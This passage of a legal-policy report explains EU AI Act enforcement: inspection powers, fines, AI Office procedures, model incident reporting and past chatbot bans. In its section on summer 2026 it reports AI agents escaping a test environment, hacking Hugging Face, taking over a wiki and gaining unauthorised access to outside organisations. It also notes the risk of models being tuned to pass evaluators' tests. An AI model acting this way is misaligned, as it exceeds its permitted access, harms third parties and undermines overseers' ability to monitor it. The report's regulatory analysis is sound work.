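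The seven-day rule does not require an order in every case. It refers to Article 19 of Regulation 2019/1020, which concerns serious risks. Under that article, the authority must first assess how severe the hazard is and how likely it is to occur. If the risk is serious, the authority must prohibit the product's supply, or have it withdrawn or recalled if nothing else will eliminate the risk. If the call centre has already suspended the program and the provider has disabled it at every other centre, the authority may only need to check in the first week that they have done so.

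### What can an authority inspect?

Most of the AI Act's investigative powers come from Regulation 2019/1020. Each member state must give its authorities at least the power to demand documents and technical data, inspect business premises without warning, buy samples under a false identity, and reverse-engineer them. A state may require a court's approval for some of these powers.

Article 74 of the AI Act allows authorities to carry out inspections and sampling remotely. An authority could therefore pose as an employer, open an account with a CV-screening service, and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. This would test the version that customers use, which may differ from the one described in the technical documentation.

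For high-risk systems, the provider must also give the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. The authority can get the source code only if it makes a reasoned request, shows that it needs the code to assess conformity, and has either exhausted the tests and audits it can do with the data and documents or found them insufficient. It must keep what it obtains confidential and delete it when it no longer needs it.

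The Act does not define "source code". This could lead to disputes, because a trained model's behaviour depends mostly on its numerical weights, which are not code in the ordinary sense. If weights don't count as source code, an authority could try to obtain them under its general power to demand technical data, without meeting the stricter conditions for source code. For many investigations, running the model on test cases would be enough.

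A national equality body can use these powers indirectly. It can ask the market surveillance authority for documents and, if these do not show whether a system discriminates, ask the authority to organise a technical test.

### Can an authority switch a system off?

Under Article 16(3) of Regulation 2019/1020, an authority can, among other measures, require a company to destroy a product or "otherwise" make it inoperable. This comes close to a power to shut down an AI system. But the company itself has to carry out the order, because neither this regulation nor the AI Act gives the authority technical control of the system.

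If a company refuses to act on a serious risk and the authority has no other effective means, the authority can demand a warning on the website or app through which customers reach the product, or the removal of content that refers to the product. If the company ignores this demand, the authority can require internet services to restrict access to the site. Blocking the site could stop a CV screener that runs in the cloud, but it would not affect copies on employers' own servers. The authority would have to address those employers directly, which it can do because the AI Act extends the powers in Regulation 2019/1020 to deployers.

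If the measures have to be taken in another member state, the authority can ask its counterpart there to take them. The other authority can refuse if the request lacks information, conflicts with EU law or would substantially impair its own work.

### Cases with their own procedures

**Wrongly classified systems.** A provider may have decided that its system is not high-risk even though its use appears in Annex III. If the authority has sufficient reason to disagree, Article 80 requires it to evaluate the classification. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into full compliance by a deadline the authority sets. The 15-day maximum does not apply, which is sensible because the provider may have to start with risk management and documentation and then carry out a conformity assessment. Article 80 provides for fines if the provider misses the deadline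 or misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Intent may be hard to prove, but the authority can examine the reasoning that the Act requires the provider to document before the system goes on sale.

Under Article 82, an authority can order a company to remove a risk posed by a high-risk AI system even if the system meets every requirement. For example, a compliant program that ranks emergency calls might give dangerously low rankings to callers with a rare speech disorder. Once the authority issues an order, the Commission must review it, but the Act sets no deadline for the review. Article 82 covers only high-risk systems. If a chatbot outside that category endangers people without breaking any rule, the authority has to use other law, such as general product safety law.

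Article 83 covers seven formal faults, including a missing CE marking, a missing registration and unavailable technical documentation. The authority sets a deadline for correcting the fault. If the provider misses it, the authority must take proportionate measures to restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system. Other faults, such as inadequate logging, are not on the list and may not endanger anyone, but an authority can still order their correction under Article 16 of Regulation 2019/1020, which applies to any non-compliant product.

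**Regulated products.** The procedures in Articles 79 to 83 do not apply to products under Section A of Annex I if the law governing those products has an equivalent procedure. For example, an authority that finds a fault in AI-based medical software would follow medical-device law, and it would normally be the authority that supervises medical devices. The AI Act does not specify who decides whether two procedures are equivalent, so a manufacturer could challenge a recall by arguing that the authority used the wrong procedure.

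### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been solely responsible for overseeing AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT now falls into both groups. It runs on OpenAI's own models, and the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

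The EU's amending law leaves some systems in the first group to national authorities, including systems for courts and systems that banks provide in direct connection with their financial services. These exceptions do not cover systems on very large platforms. Deployers outside the provider's corporate group also stay under national supervision. For example, if a model developer sells a CV screener to a supermarket chain, the Office can order the developer to fix it, but only a national authority can act against the supermarket for continuing to use it.

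The Office has the powers of a national authority and several of its own. It can seal premises during an inspection, question staff and call on the police through national authorities. It can also order a company to keep data and documents, which could stop a provider from deleting its logs after six months while the Office investigates. Regulation 2019/1020 does not expressly give national authorities that power.

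The AI Office can end a case in one of three ways: by closing it for lack of grounds, accepting commitments or adopting a non-compliance decision. Suppose the model developer offers to retrain its CV screener, test it by age group every month and give the Office the results. If the Office considers this sufficient, it can make the commitments binding and end the case. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks them or supplied misleading information, or if the facts change materially.

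If the Office finds a breach, it must first send the provider its preliminary findings. Its decision then sets a "reasonable period" for compliance. The 15-day maximum in Article 79 applies to authorities "of a Member State", so it probably does not bind the Office. A longer period would help a provider that has to retrain a large model, but would leave users exposed for longer unless the Office restricted the system in the meantime. The Office must notify a country's authority before it bans or recalls a system there.

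A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these providers can ask the Office to act, but must give well-founded reasons. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, which is a long time if people are in danger. However, it may act sooner and on its own initiative.

**Daily penalties.** The AI Office can impose a periodic penalty on a company that ignores an order, breaks a commitment or obstructs an inspection. The maximum is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. Read carelessly, this could mean 5% of a year's turnover every day, which would exceed the company's whole annual turnover within three weeks. The sensible reading is 5% of average *daily* turnover. With annual turnover *T*, the maximum daily penalty is then:

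0.05 × *T* / 365

For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, this is about €274,000 a day. If the company resisted for 60 days, it could owe about €16.4 million in addition to any fine.

### How large can the fines be?

Article 99 sets three maximum fines, each as a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover:

- €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of listed duties, including those of providers, importers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems
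- €7.5 million or 1% for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The 2026 amendment extended the lower figure to small mid-caps (companies that have recently outgrown the SME category), except for prohibited practices. The table shows the results for four hypothetical companies.

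| Company and turnover | Prohibited practice | Listed duty | Misleading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME, €20 million | €1.4 million | €600,000 | €200,000 |
| Small mid-cap, €120 million | €35 million | €3.6 million | €1.2 million |
| Large company, €400 million | €35 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| Large company, €2 billion | €140 million | €60 million | €20 million |

The small mid-cap could be fined 29% of a year's turnover for a prohibited practice, compared with 7% for the SME. For breaches of the listed duties, the percentage rises in a similar way when a company becomes too large for the mid-cap category.

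These fines are maximums. To set the actual fine, an authority considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted intentionally. It also considers whether the company reported the breach itself, cooperated and reduced the harm. If the €2 billion company disabled its biased screener on the first day and told the authority, it should pay far less than €60 million.

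Each EU member state decides to what extent authorities can fine public bodies. A publicly run emergency-call centre that ignores its duty to suspend a dangerous AI system might therefore face a large fine in one country and none in another.

### What if a provider does not report an incident?

Article 99(4) lists the duties whose breach carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The list does not include Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, but a provider that hides one may still be liable in other ways.

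Article 99(1) requires member states to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for any breach of the Act, including failure to report a serious incident under Article 73. Each state decides the amount, so a provider could face very different penalties for the same failure in Portugal and in Poland.

A provider can also break a duty listed in Article 99(4) by staying silent. The list includes the providers' obligations in Article 16, among them the duty to correct under Article 20. Article 20 also requires a provider that knows its system presents a risk to inform the authority. A provider will usually know this after a death from a wrongly ranked emergency call, so the higher maximum fine would apply if it stayed silent. Article 16 also requires a quality management system that includes a procedure for reporting incidents, so a provider without such a procedure breaks a listed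 duty even before an incident occurs.

The gap is clearest when an incident harms only property, because Article 20 does not then require the provider to inform the authority. In that case, a provider that has a good reporting procedure but ignores it once may face only the national penalty. The deployer is in a stricter position because the list includes Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty to report serious incidents.

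The AI Office, by contrast, can use Article 75c(4) to fine a company up to the maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) omits. If two companies, each with a turnover of €2 billion, fail to report the same kind of incident, the one supervised by the Office faces a fine of up to €60 million, while national law sets the maximum for the other. Companies can therefore face different penalties for equally serious failures, depending on who built the underlying model.

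### How many states have working authorities?

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the European Commission's list of single points of contact, the authorities that represent each state, covered only 8 of the 27 member states. A version of that list on the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page marks three of the eight designations as not yet final.

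Later counts are higher but do not measure the same thing. By 17 June, a tracker on artificialintelligenceact.eu showed nine states with both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Another 12 had partial arrangements, and six had designated neither. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) found 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU and three neighbouring countries by 1 September. Bulgaria was the only EU state whose arrangements were still undefined. The survey used national laws and decrees, and included authorities that were not yet on the Commission's lists.

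*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a much higher count than 41, presumably because it includes the many regulators that already supervise particular products and sectors. The Act makes these regulators responsible for AI in their own fields, so both counts can be reasonable.

These figures don't show whether an authority can test a credit scorer or has staff to respond to an incident report. The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had still not designated a national supervisor, four days after the new enforcement powers took effect. Ireland acted early, but Euronews (2025) reported that the country had divided the work among some 15 authorities. Cabas Arráiz found a similar division in about two-thirds of the countries surveyed.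 Sector regulators know their industries, but each may have only a few people who understand AI, and a rejected applicant may not know which regulator to complain to.

The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a member state that has not designated any authority. In the meantime, a state without a single point of contact lacks the formal channel for asking the AI Office to act.

### Enforcement so far

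Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor have shared the power to enforce the prohibitions and transparency rules, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission's first known step was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September, Mills reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both steps sought information and did not require a company to change or stop a system.

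The AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions and the commitments it makes binding, so any case it has completed should be public. National authorities must publish information that users need for their protection, but they do not have to publish every order, and some may have settled cases without announcing them.

The lack of orders against CV screeners or credit scorers is expected, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The prohibitions are a better test of enforcement, since most of them have applied since February 2025. Uuk's newsletter reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. It also cites a *New York Times* report that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people.

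## What happens when the fault lies in a general-purpose model?

Each company that has built a high-risk system on the faulty model must correct its own system. Article 20's duty to correct does not apply to the model's developer, because a general-purpose model is not itself a high-risk system. But developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Commission can request that they reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Unlike the high-risk rules, these powers already apply. The Commission is using them to question OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in summer 2026.

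### One fault, many systems

Suppose 25 firms sell CV-screening tools that all use the same general-purpose model over the internet. The model's developer updates it, and the new version gives slightly lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names. None of the firms has changed anything, but all 25 tools may now break the Act's requirements.

Whether a particular screener does so depends on its design. A firm that removes names before it sends CVs to the model may have no problem. The other firms can return to the earlier model version, if the developer still offers it, or disable their screeners. They could also switch to another developer's model, but that is probably a substantial modification unless they planned for it. If the developer repairs the model, all 25 screeners change again, including those that worked, so every firm has to retest.

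A small bias may be invisible to each firm separately. Suppose the update lowers the affected group's acceptance rate from 30% to 27%, and each firm compares 400 of these applicants with 400 others. If *p* is the acceptance rate and *n* the number of applicants in each group, the standard error of the difference is roughly:

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error for one firm is about 3.2 percentage points, so a 3-point gap between the groups looks like chance. The 25 firms together have 10,000 applicants in each group, which reduces the standard error to about 0.65 points and makes the same gap very strong evidence of bias. But the Act does not require the firms to pool their figures, and the developer does not normally see whom they accept.

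Even a firm that finds the fault may not tell the developer, since Article 20 does not require it to inform its suppliers. The other 24 firms may therefore hear nothing unless the firm's contract with the developer requires it to report faults.

### What must the developer report?

Only developers of models with "systemic risk" have to report incidents. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes the definition of this as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that can spread "at scale across the value chain" and significantly affect the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer can try to rebut this, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. If the 25 screeners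 use a smaller model that the Commission has not designated, the Act does not require its developer to report incidents.

Article 55(1)(c) requires the developer to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and "possible corrective measures", but not to carry out those measures. The duty to act comes from Article 55(1)(b), which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The name bias might not count as a systemic risk, because it may not be specific to advanced capabilities; much less capable models can have the same bias. Article 55 might then require the developer to report the bias but not to fix it.

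The Act requires this report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to demonstrate compliance, sets specific deadlines. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it. Those that haven't must show in another adequate way that they comply. The table compares the Code's deadlines, as summarised in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm act legal, with the maximum reporting times for high-risk systems.

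| Harm | Model developer's first report under the Code | High-risk system provider's report under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days | No separate limit |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

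The Act's definition of a serious incident lists four harms but not cybersecurity breaches, so it is unclear whether a developer must report a breach that causes none of those harms.

The Code is stricter than Article 73 about what follows the first report. The developer must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, a developer that files its first report on 6 March 2027 and resolves the incident on 1 June would have to send updates on 3 April, 1 May and 29 May, and a final report by 31 July. A developer can report several similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

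The first report must give, as far as the developer knows:

- the dates of the incident, the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement
- what the developer has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that authorities do

The final report must add a root-cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The developer must also report related patterns from its monitoring, including data on near misses. It must keep its records for at least five years.

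The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Its fields follow the Code's list, and MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) quotes the Commission's aim of consistent and transparent reporting. As act legal implies, the template surprisingly has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal questions whether this principle will hold in practice.

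### From a question to a recall

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it acts through the AI Office. The Office treats informal technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice". If these are not enough, it can use several formal powers.

| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | The developer must supply documents or answers by a deadline |
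| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk | The Office or independent experts test the model |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | The measures are necessary and appropriate | The developer must comply with certain rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules or ignored a request, intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

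The Commission does not always have to take these steps in order. It can fine a developer for breaking the rules without first requesting a measure. But under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting information, access to the model or a measure. If, during a dialogue about measures, the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and end the case. For example, a developer might promise to isolate its test environments from the internet and let outside experts check them.

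**Testing the model.** *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model through a programming interface or other means, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds that this can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. Doubt about whether "source code" covers weights could hamper national authorities, but the regulation removes that doubt for the Commission. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests, because the developer could use them to learn what the evaluators were looking for and adjust the model to pass.

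Article 93 refers to "requests", but they work like orders because Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a developer that ignores one. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Article 101 does not include the lower maximum fines that Article 99 sets for smaller companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million. This is unlikely, because the Commission must set a proportionate amount.

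Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting the amount, but it does not expressly give the Commission power to impose them. If a developer refuses to recall a model, the Commission may therefore be unable to charge it for each day of delay, although the AI Office can do so when it supervises an AI system.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

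### Why does Article 93 leave out Article 55?

Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, incidents and cybersecurity. The Commission therefore cannot use this provision to ask a developer to report a serious incident it has hidden.

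Lawmakers may have wanted the Commission to have strong evidence before intervening over systemic risk, since Article 93(1)(b) covers such risks but requires an evaluation first. That would explain why they left out the duty to reduce risks, but not why they left out the reporting duty, because checking whether a company has filed a report does not require testing its model. The omission could also be a drafting mistake, although lawmakers left it in place when they amended the Act in July 2026. A recital reproduced by Springlex, a website that republishes EU laws, supports a broader power because it refers to enforcing "the obligations" through requested measures, without excluding any. But a recital cannot create a power that the article leaves out.

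The practical effect is limited because the Commission can still demand information about the incident under Article 91 and fine the developer under Article 101, which covers any relevant breach. It can also request a recall under Article 93(1)(c) without an evaluation. On a literal reading, the Commission therefore needs more evidence to request a new safeguard than to request a recall. A court would probably resist that result and expect strong evidence for a recall, since it is the most drastic measure.

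Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures in urgent cases involving serious harm, such as keeping a model off the market. It must first make a preliminary finding that the developer has breached the Act, for example of Article 55. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the Act authorised the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and an order to keep a model off the market is arguably neither.

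### Can anyone recall downloadable weights?

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, so their meaning for models is uncertain. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access, and every system that depends on the model loses it at once. Those systems could include an emergency-call program at a centre without a fallback. Restricting the model, such as by blocking new customers or switching off one function, may be safer while companies prepare.

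Some developers instead publish their models' weights, so anyone can run a copy. These developers can remove the files from their own pages, ask other sites to do the same, warn the users they know about and publish a corrected version, but they cannot delete the copies people already have. If "recall" has the same meaning for models as for systems, it covers any measure that *aims* to end the model's use, so a developer could comply with the Commission's request while thousands of copies keep running.

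Modified copies are even harder to reach. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company does not automatically take on all of a model provider's duties by modifying or fine-tuning a model. Article 93 addresses only providers, so a request to the original developer does not bind most companies that have adapted its model, or a website that hosts a copy. National authorities can act against high-risk systems that contain the model, but they have to find each system, and a criminal who uses a copy for fraud will ignore any notice.

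For downloadable models, the most important checks have to happen before publication. Article 55 requires developers to test systemic-risk models, including open ones, and assess their risks. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but not if their models carry systemic risk.

When a general-purpose model fails, a firm that has downloaded the weights can keep using a version it has tested, and an investigator can rerun the exact model that failed. A firm that uses a hosted model could lose both the service and the evidence when the developer shuts the model down.

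### What can downstream companies demand?

The firms that sell the 25 screeners can already demand documentation. Article 53(1)(b) requires model developers to maintain information that gives these firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enables them to comply with the Act. If the developer knows about the name bias and leaves it out, the firms have a good argument that it has broken this duty. They cannot make this argument if the model is open-source and without systemic risk, because the Act exempts its developer from the duty.

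Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 25(4) will also require each firm to have a written agreement with the developer. The July 2026 amendment made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. This may help a small firm negotiate with a large developer that would otherwise insist on its standard terms. The firm still has to ask for the right terms, such as advance notice of updates, continued access to earlier versions and a contact for urgent faults.

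If the developer breaks its duties, a firm can complain to the European Commission under Article 89. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) provides a form. The firm must give its name, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give reasons for the complaint. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but a firm that depends on the developer may still hesitate to complain. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, it must hear the firm before closing them without a decision against the developer.

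The complaint must concern a breach of Articles 53 to 55. A biased model doesn't automatically break any of them, so the firm would need to allege something else, such as outdated documentation or a failure to reduce a systemic risk.

Article 75(3) lets a national authority, but not a company, ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model underlying a high-risk screener. The authority can do this if it can't finish its investigation without the information and has already made every appropriate effort to get it itself. The Office then has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

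None of these provisions gives a firm the right to a repaired model. The firm must still correct the screener immediately, so it needs a way to switch off the ranking function or use another model while the developer investigates.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The first test of these powers involved AI agents that gained access to outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent left its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

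| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models take effect |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed a serious incident report about a different event |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November | Rapporteur, a news site, reports that the Commission has asked both companies for more details |
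| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations |

OpenAI's incident report concerned a dormant German wiki that the company's agents had taken over, not Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article on a consultancy's website. The Commission did not disclose when it received the report or which article of the AI Act OpenAI had filed it under.

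Hennis doubts that the Act required a report, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. This seems right on the known facts. However, OpenAI had signed the Code, and the Code's rule that reporting is not an admission makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case. If the incident did qualify, the Commission would have to decide whether OpenAI had reported it without undue delay. The wiki activity began in the spring, and Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before they said anything publicly.

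The AI Office sent its requests about the two hacks because it thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Uuk reports that by November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

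In early December there was still no formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover incidents in internal tests?

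Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act applies to models that escape a testing environment, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, adds that the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

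On this view, a developer's duties begin when it releases the model. If a test version breaks into another company's computers, that company can rely on criminal law, cybersecurity law and claims for damages, but the AI Office has no role. A practical reason for such a rule is that developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests to find out what a model can do, and they might test less if every bad result could lead to a fine.

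The case for applying the Act is that some of its duties seem to begin before a model is released. Article 55(1)(b) requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model *will* meet the condition for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. Sources also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

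The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system of its own and puts that system into service. Recital 97 makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but not for systemic-risk models. A developer that uses an unreleased systemic-risk model to write its own software might therefore already have placed it on the market. This argument is weaker if the developer is only testing the model, because testing does not normally put a system into service.

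Opponents can also answer the argument based on the word "development". A risk can arise during development but cause harm only after release, for example if someone tampers with the training data. Article 55 could cover that risk without covering laboratory accidents.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real organisations. But the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an agent's accidental escape from a simulated environment does not fit that well.

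Much may depend on which models were involved. If a company was testing a model it already sold, the exemption for work before release would not apply. If the model was unreleased but went on sale later, the Commission could ask whether the company took the incident seriously when it assessed the released version's risks. That approach would be easier to defend in court than a claim that the Act covers every internal test. The Code's commitments on incidents apply throughout a model's life, which supports a broad reading of the Act, but signing a voluntary code does not change the Act's scope.

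Timing could limit any fine. The duties of model developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them under Article 101 has applied only since 2 August 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, so it could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before that date. The Commission could still examine conduct that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment or an overdue report.

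### How far should the Commission go?

In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the civil-society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain call for the Commission to follow its information requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined the letter. The groups also point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

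The argument for independent checks is strong, because a company under investigation has an interest in describing its own incident favourably. Article 92 allows an evaluation if the company's information is insufficient, and the AI Office had already found the documents the company provided voluntarily inadequate. But the Commission's gradual approach has a legal basis. The Commission must assess the formal replies before it can decide that they are insufficient too, unless it opens an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk.

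Removing models from the market would suit these incidents less well than the letter suggests. If a model escapes from a test before its release, there is nothing to recall, and withdrawing the developer's other models would not make the test environment more secure. Binding commitments on isolation, monitoring and outside checks would address that problem more directly. Withdrawal would make more sense if an evaluation found that a model already on sale could do the same thing when customers use it.

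## What have earlier AI shutdowns and recalls shown?

Companies can usually block an AI system within days, but repairs take longer and are hard to verify. Outsiders tested repairs to Grok's image generator and Tesla's Autopilot, and in both cases found signs that the fault remained.

These cases arose under data protection, online safety, vehicle, medical-device and consumer law. None arose under the AI Act's high-risk rules, which do not apply yet.

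| Case | What set it off | Measure | Speed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data breach, unlawful training, no age check | Order to stop using Italians' data | Blocked in about a day, back in four weeks | A court annulled the later fine |
| Replika, Italy, 2023 | Risks to minors, no legal basis for using data | Same kind of order | Conditional return after almost five months | The age check was still deficient |
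| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Inadequate answers about data use | Same kind of order | App left the stores before the order | No known repair |
| Grok, 2026 | Sexual deepfakes of real people | Investigations and a Dutch court ban | 11 days to the first technical limits | An undressing video was still possible in March |
| Tesla Autopilot, US, 2023 | Crashes involving inattentive drivers | Recall by software update | Two-year investigation, then an update within days | The regulator doubted the remedy |
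| Everalbum, US, 2021 | Face recognition built on users' photos without proper consent | Order to delete the models | Up to 90 days | The company had to confirm deletion under oath |

### Italy's orders against three chatbots

The ChatGPT case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI quickly fixed the bug, but on 30 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no evident legal basis for training on personal data, gave people too little information and did not check users' ages.

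OpenAI cut off Italian users almost immediately and restored the service on 28 April. By then it had added a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about users' age. The Garante had also wanted people to be able to correct false statements about themselves, but accepted deletion where correction was technically impossible. OpenAI could therefore meet the conditions without rebuilding its model.

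The formal case took much longer. In November 2024 the Garante decided to fine OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches. OpenAI had set up an EU base in Ireland before the Garante reached its decision, and the GDPR normally gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base.

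The AI Act gives no such lead role to a provider's home country, so an Italian authority could act against a system built by an Irish company. But a court could annul a national authority's order for a similar reason if only the AI Office supervises the provider.

The Garante blocked **Replika**, an AI companion app made by the US company Luka, on 2 February 2023. *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*, a Moldovan data-protection page on datepersonale.md, reports that Luka had not checked users' ages until then, although it said minors were excluded. In June the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka added an age check and other safeguards. Technical tests later showed that the age check still had several deficiencies.

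The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. According to *AI*, a notice from the EU's data protection board (EDPB), the Garante also ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR and reserved the right to examine separately how the company used personal data throughout the life of the underlying AI. Luka was challenging the decision in court when the Garante announced it in its own *AI*. Evidently, a system can return to the market before its problems are fully fixed.

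**DeepSeek.** The Garante gave the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot 20 days to explain how they used personal data. According to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, they replied early and claimed that they did not operate in Italy, had removed the app from app stores and were not subject to the GDPR. The Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and prohibited them from processing Italian users' data the same day, 30 January.

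Global Trade Alert's *Italy* describes the order against DeepSeek's chatbot as a block from app stores, but the app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores. The database lists the measure as still in force. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, and an order about the chatbot's use of data does not affect copies that people run on their own computers.

### Grok: eleven days to the first limits

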